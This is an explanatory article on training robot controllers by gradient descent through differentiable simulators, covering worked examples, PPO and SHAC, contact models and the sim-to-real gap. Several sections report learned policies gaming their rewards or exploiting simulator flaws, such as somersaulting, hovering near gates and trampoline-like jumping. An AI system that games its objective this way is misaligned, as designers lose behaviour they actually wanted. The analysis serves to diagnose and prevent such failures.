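# Degenerate solutions in gradient-based robot control through differentiable simulators, and the sim-to-real gap

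## How a differentiable simulator trains a controller

A physics simulator is a program that predicts how a robot and the objects around it will move. A differentiable simulator also computes derivatives, which measure how much the outcome of a motion would change if a motor command, a controller setting or a physical quantity such as friction changed slightly. Engineers can use these derivatives to train a robot's controller by gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks. Each round of training shifts every adjustable number in the controller slightly in the direction that lowers a measure of error.

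Roboticists call the controller a policy. It is usually a neural network that maps observations (joint angles, the tilt of the body, sometimes a camera image) to motor commands. The designer defines a loss, a single number that measures error on the task, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a cup at the end of a reach. Many researchers use a reward instead, which is the loss with the sign reversed.

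*A Differentiable Physics Engine for Deep Learning in Robotics* (Degrave, Hermans and colleagues, 2016) describes an early differentiable simulator and its use in training controllers with up to two million weights. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (Newbury, Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of others. Training through a differentiable simulator sometimes produces a policy that has a very low loss but behaves in a way nobody intended, and a policy that works in simulation may fail on the real robot. Both failures are easier to understand with a clear picture of what the simulator computes.

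### One time step

A simulator advances in small jumps of time. For the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, Lu and Chen (2026), in *∇Mimic*, let the policy issue a command every 20 milliseconds and split each of those intervals into four physics steps of 5 milliseconds. Write s(t) for the state at step t, meaning all positions and velocities, and a(t) for the action, meaning the motor commands. One step is then a function f:

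s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) describes what f contains in MuJoCo, a simulator widely used in robotics. Collision detection measures the distances between nearby surfaces and finds the pairs that touch. A solver computes the contact forces between them. The simulator uses Newton's second law, in a form suited to jointed bodies, to calculate accelerations from the motor forces, gravity and contact forces. An integrator uses the accelerations to update the velocities, and the velocities to update the positions.

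A differentiable simulator also computes the derivatives of f, and most engines do this by automatic differentiation. This method treats a simulation step as a sequence of simple operations with known derivatives, such as additions, multiplications and sines, and combines those derivatives using the chain rule. The result for each step is two tables of numbers, called Jacobians. One contains the derivatives of each entry of the next state with respect to each entry of the current state, and the other contains its derivatives with respect to each motor command.

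### From the loss back to the policy

Suppose the loss L depends only on the final state s(T), and the policy has weights θ, so that a(t) = π(s(t), θ). A weight influences the action at every step. Each action changes the next state, and all later states inherit the change. The chain rule adds up these routes, which Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, write as a sum of products. In the present notation:

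dL/dθ = Σ over t of dL/ds(T) · A(T−1) · A(T−2) · … · A(t+1) · B(t)

B(t) is the effect of the weights on s(t+1) through the action at step t. A(t) is the full effect of s(t) on s(t+1), directly through the physics and indirectly through the action, which the policy computes from its observation of s(t). If the loss also depends on intermediate states, each of them adds a similar term.

The efficient way to evaluate the sum is from the left. The program starts with dL/ds(T), multiplies by one Jacobian at a time while moving backward from the last step to the first, and collects the contribution of the weights at each step. Degrave and colleagues point out that this method, backpropagation through time, has long been used for recurrent neural networks, and that the simulator acts as one more layer. It requires a modest multiple of the computation for one simulation, regardless of the number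 of weights. In their tests, it slowed computation by roughly a factor of ten, and that factor barely rose between a controller with about a thousand weights and one with over a million. The main computational burden is memory, because the program must store or recompute the states of the forward run for use in the backward sweep. Over hundreds of steps, the product of Jacobians can also grow extremely large or shrink to nearly zero.

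Once the program has dL/dθ, it subtracts a small multiple of it from θ, runs the simulation again with the new weights, and repeats.

### A point mass and three pushes

Take a mass of 1 kg at rest at position 0 on a frictionless track, with a target at 10 m. Each step lasts one second, and the only thing to choose is the force, in newtons, during each of three steps. With x for position and v for velocity, the step map is

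v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1)

and the loss is half the squared miss distance, L = ½ (x(3) − 10)². Start with a force of 1 N at every step. The mass ends at 6 m and the loss is 8.

The backward pass starts at the final state. The derivative of L with respect to the final position is 6 − 10 = −4, and with respect to the final velocity it is 0, since the loss contains no velocity term. One extra newton in the last step moves the final position by one metre, so the derivative for the last force is −4. Multiplying (−4, 0) by the Jacobian (rows 1, 1 and 0, 1) gives the derivatives one step earlier, (−4, −4). The velocity derivative is no longer zero because velocity at that moment affects how far the mass moves in the remaining second. The middle force changes both position and velocity, so its derivative is −4 − 4 = −8. Multiplying by the Jacobian again gives (−4, −8), so the derivative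 for the first force is −12, the largest in magnitude because that force has the most time to move the mass.

| Step | Force (N) | Velocity after (m/s) | Position after (m) | Derivative of loss | New force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | −4 | 1.2 |

The last column gives the new forces, each equal to the old force minus 0.05 times the derivative. With these forces, the mass reaches 8.8 m and the loss drops from 8 to 0.72. A second round brings the mass to 9.64 m and the loss to about 0.06.

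The parameters here were the three forces. A policy replaces them with a rule, for instance a force proportional to the remaining distance, a(t) = θ · (10 − x(t)). With θ = 0.1, the forces are 1, 0.9 and 0.71 N, the mass has reached only 5.51 m after the third step, and the loss is about 10.1. The backward sweep now runs through the rule as well, because a harder early push shortens the remaining distance and so weakens the later pushes. The resulting gradient is dL/dθ ≈ −226. Subtracting 0.0003 times this gradient raises θ to 0.168, and the same rule then takes the mass to 8.71 m, with a loss of 0.84. A neural network policy has thousands of weights instead of a single θ, but the computation is the same.

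Models this crude have been used to train controllers for real robots. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026), Zhang, Song and colleagues ran the forward simulation in a realistic, non-differentiable simulator and took the gradients for navigation from a point-mass model and those for walking from a rigid-body model. The resulting policy steered six physical quadrupeds across places including a forest and a narrow bridge with no further training on the robots, which is called zero-shot transfer. The vision-based drone policies in *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024) also learned from gradients of point-mass dynamics.

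### Gradients with and without the physics

Differentiating through the simulated physics gives a first-order gradient. The alternative is a zeroth-order gradient, which the program estimates from sampled outcomes alone. It adds random noise to the actions, runs the simulation, and compares the resulting loss with the loss without noise. In the simplest case, where the parameters are the actions themselves, *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) defines the estimate from one sample as the change in loss times the noise, divided by the variance of the noise.

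For the point mass, this estimate is very noisy. Suppose the noise on each force has a standard deviation of 0.1 N, and one draw is +0.1, −0.1 and 0. The mass ends at 6.1 m and the loss falls by 0.395. The estimated gradient is (−3.95, +3.95, 0), while the exact one is (−12, −8, −4), so the second entry even has the wrong sign. The average over many draws converges on the exact gradient, but single estimates for the first force scatter around −12 with a standard deviation of about 19, so averaging a hundred simulations still leaves an error of about 2. Under the same noise, the first-order gradient from a single simulation scatters by about 1.1.

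The advantage of first-order gradients grows with the number of parameters. Degrave and colleagues optimised the six numbers that describe a ball's initial motion in 88 iterations with first-order gradients, against 2,422 with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that is zeroth-order, meaning it needs no derivatives. For a robot arm with 17,284 controller weights, gradient descent came within 4 cm of the target after 100 simulations, while CMA-ES had made no significant progress after 60,000. CMA-ES is a weak baseline at that size, though, and later zeroth-order methods can train large networks. Suh and colleagues show that stiff or chaotic dynamics can make the first-order gradient estimate noisier than the zeroth-order one, and that sudden jumps in the physics can bias the first-order estimate while the zeroth-order one stays correct on average. Zeroth-order methods also work with any simulator,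 and simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor can now generate samples quickly.

The standard zeroth-order method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, and many simulated robots run it for a fixed number of steps. For each action, PPO then estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a learned value function predicted for that state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. PPO uses each batch of data several times. To keep the policy from drifting too far from the one that produced the batch, it tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a band,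 typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. Schulman and colleagues describe PPO as using first-order optimisation because it takes ordinary gradient steps on the network's weights, but it is zeroth-order with respect to the physics, which enters only through sampled outcomes. According to Lu and Chen, almost all policies that make humanoid robots imitate recorded human motion are trained with zeroth-order methods, chiefly PPO.

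Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC) is the usual first-order counterpart. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, designed it to avoid differentiating through a whole episode, which in their humanoid task lasts 1,000 steps. SHAC cuts the episode into windows of, for example, 32 steps and maximises

J = r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γ^(h−1) r(h−1) + γ^h V(s(h))

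where r(t) is the reward at step t of the window, h is the window's length, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and V is a critic, a network that predicts the reward still to come from a given state. Inside the window the gradient runs through the simulator. At the window's end it runs through the critic, so the policy also learns to finish in a state with good prospects. (PPO's value function only serves as a yardstick for sampled actions.) The next window starts where the last one stopped, but no gradient crosses the boundary. On a simulated humanoid driven by more than 150 muscles, SHAC cut training time by a factor of more than 17 against the best established reinforcement learning method. It has not carried over to everything. When Lu and Chen tried it on whole-body motion tracking with the G1, every run stopped within minutes on exploding gradients. Their own first-order method,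 which limits the influence of extreme samples, reached in 20 minutes a score that PPO on the same simulator had not reached after six hours.

### Why contact is the difficult part

The point mass never touched anything, but walking and grasping consist largely of contact, which simulators model in different ways. In a hard contact model, rigid bodies may not overlap. There is no force while a gap separates them, and when they meet, the force jumps to whatever value keeps them apart. In a soft contact model, bodies may overlap slightly, and a spring-like force pushes them apart. Contact stiffness is how sharply that force rises as the overlap grows, and higher values come closer to hard contact.

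A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and contact causes problems because it can make that effect large or zero. For example, a small change can make a foot catch a step it had just cleared. Paulus and colleagues use a billiard shot to illustrate the zero case. If the white ball misses the black one, it still misses after a slight change to the shot, so the derivative of the black ball's final position is zero and gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the shot. Shu and colleagues mention a ball that drops onto a table and comes to rest, whose final position does not depend on the height of the drop. The zero derivative in that case is physically correct, so a better simulator would not remove it.

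Softening the contact spreads the abrupt force over a short distance, which makes the derivatives better behaved but the simulation less realistic. Paulus and colleagues describe this tradeoff in MuJoCo-type simulators, where stiff settings give realistic contact but inaccurate gradients, and soft settings widen the gap between simulation and reality. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) cites heavily softened contact as the reason first-order policy learning has largely stayed in simulation. Researchers also haven't agreed on a single way to differentiate a collision. Zhong, Han and Brikis (2022), in *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts*, compared four common formulations and found that their gradients are not always correct.

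### Degenerate solutions

A degenerate solution is a policy or motion that scores well on the loss but does not do what the designer wanted. When training through a differentiable simulator goes wrong, there are three places to look:

- The loss omits part of the intent. Degrave and colleagues trained a simulated quadruped for average speed alone and got a hopping gait with a somersault every three steps.
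- The simulated physics differs from real physics. A gripper may settle on a grasp that holds under simplified contact and slips on a real object, a symptom that Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*.
- The gradient does not point where the loss improves. In one model of a mass bouncing off a surface, Paulus and colleagues found that the derivative with respect to the starting height had the wrong sign, so each update moves the height the wrong way.

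The loss in the three-push example is incomplete if the designer wanted the mass to stop at the target, because it has no term for stopping. After full training, the pushes bring the mass to exactly 10 m, but it arrives at about 4.7 m/s and is well past the target a second later.

When the loss is incomplete or the simulator's physics is wrong, the optimiser still works as intended. The loss falls, but the robot learns wrong behaviour that scores well, and only someone watching the robot will notice. A misleading gradient usually leads to a poor or stalled result, which is visible in the loss. Strictly, such a policy is failed rather than degenerate. The distinction is not sharp, however, because Suh and colleagues found that an error in the gradient can also lead training to a different local minimum, and so affect which of several solutions it reaches.

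A gradient can be exactly right for the simulator and still be useless for the robot if the simulator's physics are wrong. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) call a gradient estimate unbiased if it is unbiased for the objective inside the simulation, and they treat errors of transfer to the real world as a separate matter.

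### The sim-to-real gap

Those errors of transfer appear in the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on the physical robot. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, the gap is

gap(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Aljalbout and colleagues call this quantity the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. The size of one gap does not determine the size of the other. No simulator reproduces friction, battery voltage and flexing joints exactly, but a policy that tolerates the differences can perform equally well in both environments. Even a small modelling error can ruin the real-world performance of a policy that depends on it.

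An incomplete loss does not necessarily cause a sim-to-real gap. If the simulated physics were accurate, the somersaulting quadruped would also somersault on a real floor, at the same speed and with the same score. *Physical AI* (2026) nevertheless treats one such case as part of the reality gap and calls it the "objective gap". In this case, a simulator counts a part as inserted because it has reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. Engineers can check for a suspected error in the dynamics by replaying identical commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses. That comparison may not reveal an error in the objective, so they have to check the success criterion against what physically happened.

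## Losses that leave out part of what the designer wants

Training optimizes only what the loss measures, but designers usually want more than that. For instance, they expect the robot to stay upright and to stand still when it has no command to move. Designers often leave these requirements out of the loss because they seem too obvious to mention or are hard to write as a formula.

### The somersaulting quadruped

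Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues (2024), in *DiffSim2Real*, credit Degrave and colleagues with the first walking policy trained purely in a differentiable simulator, and add that it showed "undesirable behaviors like front flips". The original paper describes a simulated 28.7 kg quadruped with three quarters of its weight in its torso and one motor in each shoulder and elbow. Its policy was a neural network with 17,952 weights, and the only inputs were a sine and a cosine wave at 1.5 Hz. The network therefore received a timing signal but no information about the robot's posture. The score was the average speed of the spine over 10 seconds.

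After 500 simulations, or about an hour on one processor, the robot's somersaulting gait reached 1.17 m/s. Judged by speed alone, it is much better than the 0.7 m/s trot that Degrave and colleagues had earlier tuned by hand for the same robot.

The policy never ran on hardware, and inaccurate physics may have helped it. Each motor could produce only 4 Nm, or 40 N at the end of a 10 cm lever, while the robot weighs about 280 N. But the somersaults can score well without a simulator error, unlike the trampoline-like hopping that results from errors in how some simulators model contact.

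Degrave and colleagues suggest adding energy efficiency to the loss to get more lifelike gaits, though they did not try it. Suppose the score becomes speed minus a weight λ times the power used. The trot then scores higher than the somersaults only if λ times the extra power the somersaults use exceeds 0.47 m/s. It scores higher than standing still, which is how the robot starts training, only if λ times the trot's own power is below 0.7 m/s. Both conditions can hold only if the somersaults use at least 1.67 times as much power as the trot.

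### Success without a slope

Success in a robot task is often a yes-or-no event, which gives a differentiable simulator no useful gradient to train on. *ABPT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a racing drone that has to fly through a series of gates. The drone's reward combines a term for the distance to the next gate with a fixed bonus for passing through. The bonus has zero derivative, so backpropagation through time improves only the distance term. PPO does not have this problem because the outcomes it samples include the bonus.

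How much the missing derivative matters depends on the rest of the reward. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare racing with landing in *VisFly-Lab*, a later version of the same work. In landing, the smooth terms already train the drone to slow down and descend, and the bonus only confirms the touchdown. In racing, the bonus is what makes flying through a gate score higher than hovering in front of it. Plain backpropagation through time did worst of the four methods they tested on racing, and quickly settled in a local optimum.

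One fix is to replace the bonus with a similarly shaped smooth function. Li and colleagues tried −5 log(d + 0.01) and 1/(d + 0.05), where d is the distance to the gate in metres. Both rise steeply close to the gate. Drones trained with the second function passed about as many gates on average as those trained with the best method in the study, but their results varied much more. They were also more likely to hover near a gate, where they could collect reward repeatedly, instead of flying to the next one.

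Hovering is attractive because the drone earns the bonus once per gate but the smooth substitute at every time step. Hovering 10 cm short of the gate earns 1/0.15, or about 6.7 per step. Now suppose that the drone races at constant speed through gates 5 m apart, and that d switches to the next gate after each pass. The substitute then drops to 0.2 at every switch and averages about 0.9 per step. Under these assumptions hovering earns about seven times as much as racing, so even a perfect optimiser would produce hovering if this were the only term.

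A distance term can cause trouble even when its best possible value coincides with success. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) considers tasks in which the robot has to reach a goal state. Rewarding closeness to the goal preserves the right global optimum but can create local optima elsewhere. If a wall stands between the robot and its goal, for example, the robot may stop at the nearest point on the wrong side, because every small step away from there increases the distance. The paper proposes running the policy more than once on the same task, taking the endpoint of the run that finished closer to the goal as an estimate of the local optimum, and using the reward to push later attempts away from it.

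The remedy in *VisFly-Lab* keeps the yes-or-no bonus and, like SHAC, uses a critic whose predictions include the bonuses. It trains on the average of two gradients, one through the simulated flight and one through the critic's prediction at the start of the window. This method reached the highest reward on all four drone tasks, including racing, where it beat PPO. However, when Li and colleagues removed the gradient through the simulated flight, racing performance hardly changed. The critic, which does not need a differentiable simulator, seems to account for nearly all of the performance on that task.

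Rewarding speed of approach instead of closeness in the smooth term also helped. Both this method and SHAC passed more gates, although plain backpropagation through time still failed. A hovering drone gets no reward from this term because it isn't approaching the gate. *ABPT* advises designers to build rewards from smooth quantities as far as possible, because even the combined method can struggle when yes-or-no terms dominate. This is reasonable advice for getting a usable gradient, but designers still have to check whether the robot can collect the smooth reward without doing the task.

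### What tracking rewards permit

Another common substitute rewards the robot for staying close to a commanded speed or a recorded motion. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, derives several ways in which such rewards can go wrong and illustrates them with measurements from training a humanoid. The measurements come from a single simulated robot, 1.91 m tall, trained with PPO from one random seed. They are therefore no evidence of how often training through a differentiable simulator has the same result. The algebra is more general because it concerns where the reward has its maximum, and not how an optimiser looks for it. (Whether stronger optimisers exploit such gaps more is a separate question.)

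Take a robot whose commanded speed is zero. A popular tracking reward is the Gaussian exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the actual speed and σ sets the width. Designers like it because it is smooth and bounded. Let g(v) stand for every other effect that drifting has on the total reward. Stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still, for example. The total is

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

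The Gaussian's derivative is zero at v = 0, so f′(0) = g′(0). If g′(0) is even slightly positive, the robot can increase its reward by drifting forward. With σ = 0.5 m/s, the Gaussian is still 0.85 at a drift of 0.2 m/s, and the humanoid crept forward whenever the commanded velocity was zero.

The proof guarantees some drift but gives little indication of its size. For a weak incentive, the best speed is roughly σ²g′(0)/2. An incentive of 0.1 per m/s therefore produces a drift of only about 1 cm/s, which some applications could tolerate. A drift of 0.2 m/s requires an incentive of about 1.4 per m/s.

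Bora fixed the problem by subtracting λ|v| from the reward when the command is zero. The penalty grows with slope λ as soon as v moves away from zero, so standing still is a local maximum of the reward whenever g′(0) is less than λ. With λ = 1.5, the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. The new reward is not differentiable at v = 0, where the smooth reward failed.

A second kind of failure occurs in joints that the reward has no term for. The position of such a joint depends on its small side effects on the other terms. If those effects always favour turning further in one direction, the best position is the end of the joint's range. This happened to the humanoid's waist after Bora removed a penalty on its rotation for training on rough terrain. The waist stayed at its 45-degree limit for every step, which was wrong only because designers do not want a humanoid to walk with its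 torso turned sideways. The policy's logged results looked better than those of the corrected policy, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%. The two rewards contain different terms, so comparing them means little, but the fall rates suggest that twisting did help the robot balance.

A strong enough quadratic penalty on the distance from a rest position would pull the joint back from its limit. Bora instead gave the waist a commanded angle and rewarded the robot for matching it. The new term is also a Gaussian, so it is flat at its target, and in later training the waist missed its commanded angle by about 3 to 4 degrees on average.

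### Averages that hide a failure

Averaging can conceal a failure from the designer even when the loss contains the right quantity. Bora trained the humanoid to lift one leg by following a reference motion that grew larger in stages. The training program moved on to the next stage whenever the tracking error, averaged over all joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. Suppose one of J joints misses its target by e for a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. Then

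average error ≤ ρe/J + ε

With ten joints and ρ = 0.3, a miss of one radian adds only 0.03 to the average. If the other errors are negligible, the test accepts misses of up to 8 radians, which is more than a full turn. The lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians, while the average was 0.06 to 0.07. The robot kept both feet on the floor and passed every check. A rule against falling did not help because a robot with both feet down rarely falls.

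An average error can stay below a threshold despite such a miss, but its derivative with respect to the hip's error is not zero, so lifting the leg would still have improved the average. The reference motion prevented this because its lifted pose put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, and a robot that copied the pose would have toppled. Falling carried a large penalty, so the robot scored best by following the reference approximately with both feet on the ground. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a real leg lift. Leaning the reference 20 degrees over the supporting leg brought the centre of mass to within 2 cm of where it needed to be. The foot then stayed in the air when the robot simply replayed the corrected motion.

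For the test between stages, Bora recommends checking the largest error among the moving joints and requiring the lifted foot to carry less than 1 N for part of the swing and reach a minimum height. The force condition matters because foot height alone had been misleading. During training, the height measure was 61 to 69% of its target because random ankle movements from exploration noise tipped the loaded foot onto its toe. With the noise off, the policy did not lift the foot at all. A yes-or-no check like this has no useful derivative, but the test between stages doesn't need one. Designers who train with first-order gradients can therefore use exact success criteria as tests outside the loss.

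### Tasks written in temporal logic

In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) tried to put the exact criterion into the training signal by writing it in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a situation develops over time. The language combines simple conditions, such as "the torso is above 1 m", with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

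Their example is a car that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant rate, a, so it stops after 50/a metres. There are parking areas from 10 to 20 m and from 30 to 40 m, with grass in between. The formula requires the car to end up in a parking area, stay there, and never touch the grass. Braking at 2.5 to 5 m/s² satisfies it. Braking at 1.5 m/s² also leaves the car in a parking area, at 33 m, but the car crosses the grass first. A loss that checks only whether the final position is in a parking area would accept this too, even though it violates the formula.

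Standard software translates the formula into an automaton, a kind of flowchart whose states record how much of the task the robot has completed. A run satisfies the formula if it visits certain states, called accepting states, infinitely often. If each visit earns a reward, with suitable discounting, the expected total approaches the probability of satisfying the formula as the discount factor approaches 1. This score is correct but has almost no slope. In the parking example, it jumps at braking rates of 2.5 and 5 m/s² and is nearly flat elsewhere.

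Bozkurt and colleagues make the score differentiable in four steps:

- They write each condition as g(s) > 0, where g might be the torso's height minus the limit, and replace the yes-or-no answer with the probability 1/(1 + exp(−g(s))). With heights in centimetres, a torso 2 cm above the limit counts as above it with probability 0.88, and a torso 2 cm below with probability 0.12.
- They multiply these probabilities to get the probability of each combination of true and false conditions.
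- They let the automaton occupy all its states at once, each with some probability, and update the probabilities at every time step by matrix multiplication.
- They set the reward at each step to a constant times the total probability of the accepting states.

Every operation has a derivative, so the gradient can run from the score through the automaton and the physics to the policy's weights.

The simulated tests used a cart with a hinged pole and three legged robots called Hopper, Cheetah and Ant. Two first-order methods, SHAC and a variant that adjusts the length of its windows, learned from the softened score. The comparison methods, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic, do not differentiate the physics. On the cart, the first-order methods came close to satisfying the formula within 20 million simulation steps, with scores above 0.8 out of 1. Soft Actor-Critic had learned nothing useful after 100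 million steps in any of its five runs, and PPO failed in one. On Hopper, PPO needed all 100 million steps to converge, while the first-order methods needed 20 million. On Cheetah and Ant, PPO ended with a worse policy than the first-order methods did.

In two further experiments, this advantage depended on both a complicated task and a differentiable score. When SHAC and its variant learned from the exact yes-or-no score, they mostly did worse than PPO and Soft Actor-Critic, and found no reasonable policy for Cheetah or Ant. Softening the score made no difference to PPO and Soft Actor-Critic. With much simpler formulas, such as one that only required the robot to reach a certain speed, every method succeeded.

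Softening involves a trade-off similar to that of soft contact. A steep probability curve stays close to the original condition, but its gradients are very large at the boundary and almost zero away from it. Making the curve shallower gives a usable slope but also rewards near misses. Bozkurt and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the softened and exact scores, but the proof covers only the case in which every condition is evaluated wrongly at once, and a single error can be enough to move the automaton to the wrong state. Discounting can also distort the result. If the discount factor is too low, a policy that visits an accepting state at each of the first 1,000 steps and never again can outscore one that visits an accepting state every 1,000 steps forever, although only the second satisfies the formula.

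A policy that fully satisfies a formula can still fail to do what the designer wants if the formula leaves out part of the task. The legged-robot task used by Bozkurt and colleagues is a counterexample to their claim that specifying a task in temporal logic inherently prevents mismatches between intended and learned behaviour. They describe the task as accelerating forward and then coming to a full stop, but the formula only requires the forward speed to exceed a target at some moment and fall below zero at some later moment. A robot that reaches the target speed, rocks backward for an instant and then runs on would satisfy that part of the formula. To require a real stop, the formula would need the form used for the parked car, in which the speed must eventually get close to zero and stay there. They do not report a policy that exploited this gap. The formula also leaves out energy use and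 the orientation of the body, so it permits somersaults as long as the part of the body whose height it tracks stays high enough.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to find by reading. In an experiment reported in *STL* (2023), people with and without training in formal methods tried to judge from temporal logic specifications whether a system would behave as it should. The results suggest that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts overestimate how easy they are.

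## Controllers that exploit errors in the simulated physics

Errors in the simulated physics can lead to degenerate solutions even when the loss covers everything the designer wants. Training has no access to the real world, so it fits the controller to the simulator's errors as well as to its correct physics. If an error offers an easier way to reduce the loss, the controller will tend to exploit it. Unlike the quadruped's somersaults, the resulting motion works only in the simulator.

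Some of these errors are bugs, but others are deliberate. Designers soften contact to get usable derivatives, and the policy then trains with that softened contact.

### A floor made of springs

A common way to soften contact is to put an imaginary spring and damper under each foot. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, tested this on a simulated quadruped. They took the contact law from dFlex, the simulator that Xu and colleagues had used for SHAC. Let d be the depth to which a foot has sunk into the floor, and v_n its vertical velocity, which is negative on the way down. The floor pushes up with the force

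f_n = k_p d − k_d min(v_n, 0) if d ≥ 0, and f_n = 0 otherwise

The first term is the spring, and the second is the damper, which acts only while the foot is moving into the floor. In SI units, the stiffness k_p was 12,000 newtons per metre and the damping k_d was 3 newton-seconds per metre.

To see what kind of floor this is, take a robot of 30 kg standing on four feet. (The mass is an assumption.) Each foot carries 7.5 kg, or about 74 N, so it sinks 74/12,000 m, which is about 6 mm. The damping ratio measures how quickly a bounce dies out:

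ζ = k_d / (2 √(k_p m)) = 3 / (2 √(12,000 × 7.5)) = 0.005

A mass on a spring settles without bouncing at a damping ratio of 1, but at 0.005 it loses almost no energy. If the robot lands with its legs locked, it leaves the floor with about 99% of its landing speed, or over 98% if the damper also worked on the way up. Dropped from 10 cm, it sinks about 4 cm into the floor and rebounds to about 9.8 cm. Bending legs would absorb some of the energy, but the floor would still absorb very little. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed mass, since the damping ratio for a 15 kg robot is 0.007.

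More damping would make the floor less bouncy but the force less smooth. Schwarke and colleagues point out that the damping term makes an otherwise smooth model discontinuous. The damper switches on at the moment of touch, so the force jumps by k_d times the landing speed. For the 10 cm drop, which ends at 1.4 m/s, the jump is about 4 N per foot. A damping ratio of 1 would need k_d = 600 and would raise the jump to 840 N.

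Their friction law has a similar weakness. With v_t for the sliding velocity and μ for the friction coefficient, the sideways force is

f_t = −(v_t / |v_t|) · min(k_f |v_t|, μ f_n)

with k_f = 900. Real dry friction can hold a foot still. Here the friction force is zero when the foot is still and grows in proportion to its speed, up to the usual limit μ f_n, so a foot can only resist a sideways push by sliding. On a 10-degree slope, each foot of the 30 kg robot needs about 13 N of friction, which it gets by creeping downhill at 1.4 cm/s.

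*Experimental Validation of Contact Dynamics for In-Hand Manipulation* (Kolbert, Chavan-Dafle and Rodriguez, 2017) compared MuJoCo, which uses a different soft contact model, with measurements from a real robot arm and found a similar creep. In the experiment, a gripper held an object and pushed it against a fixed surface while force sensors and motion tracking recorded the result 250 times a second. In MuJoCo, the object began to slide down between the fingers before it touched the surface, and Kolbert and colleagues found this very difficult to prevent. Stiffer contact reduced the effects of softness, but above a certain stiffness the simulation became unstable. They add that better tuning might have helped. The experiment involved no optimiser, so it does not show a controller exploiting the error.

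### A quadruped on soft, hard and smoothed ground

Schwarke and colleagues did observe exploitation in a simulated quadruped with 12 motorised joints that had to walk on flat ground. The largest reward term was for moving forward at 1 m/s. Two terms with half that weight rewarded a body height of 0.45 m and an upright posture, and two very small ones discouraged large actions and fast joint movements. An episode ended after 10 seconds, or earlier if the body dropped below 0.25 m.

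Policies were trained with SHAC on three main contact models: a spring-damper floor, hard contact, and a smoothed version of hard contact in which the contact force fades in instead of switching on. The learning curves were averaged over five random seeds.

| Contact model in training | Reward | Resulting motion | Same policy on hard contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring-damper | Highest | Trampoline-like jumping | Falls after a few time steps |
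| Hard | Lower | Walking, sometimes with odd footholds | Already trained there |
| Smoothed | Similar to hard | Smooth, steady walking | Keeps walking |

A designer who compared only the learning curves would have chosen the jumping policy. Schwarke and colleagues attribute its higher reward to jumping, which uses the floor's springiness. They do not break the reward down by term, so it is unclear whether the gain came mainly from steadier speed, better posture or less joint effort.

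The reward did not penalize jumping. A penalty for having all four feet in the air would probably have stopped it, but would not have corrected the simulated physics. The policy would still have trained on a floor that gives way by several millimetres and returns nearly all the energy of a step, and training might have produced a less conspicuous way to exploit that.

Stiffening the springs would address the cause, but when Schwarke and colleagues tried it, the gradients quickly grew out of control. Training with this model therefore depended on the same softness that the policy exploited.

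The jumping is stronger evidence of exploitation than the fall because it depends on a floor that behaves like a trampoline. A policy can fall on unfamiliar ground without having exploited anything, and the transfer test covered only one policy. The experiment does not show that first-order gradients were responsible, because the comparison with PPO used only the hard-contact model. On that model, PPO and SHAC reached nearly the same reward, and PPO learned a stable gait.

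The odd footholds under hard contact probably have a different cause, because the forward physics was more accurate there. Schwarke and colleagues suspect that jumps in the dynamics made the gradient misleading. The smoothed model avoided both problems in simulation. Policies trained with it walked on hard contact even when the smoothing was fairly strong, and the most promising variant reduced the smoothing as training went on.

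### Forces that act before bodies touch

A spring-damper floor pushes only after a foot has sunk into it. Some models go further and start pushing while there is still a gap, because the derivative is otherwise zero until the bodies meet. Beker, Gürtler and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Analytical Formulation of Collision Detection and Rigid Body Dynamics*, describe one such model. Leaving out damping, the force between a point and a flat surface separated by a gap φ is

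f = k ε ln(1 + exp(−φ/ε))

where k is the stiffness and ε sets the amount of smoothing. With k = 12,000 N/m and ε = 1 mm (values chosen for illustration), the force is 8.3 N when the surfaces just touch, 3.8 N at a gap of 1 mm and 0.08 N at 5 mm. A controller could use this force to nudge a light object without touching it.

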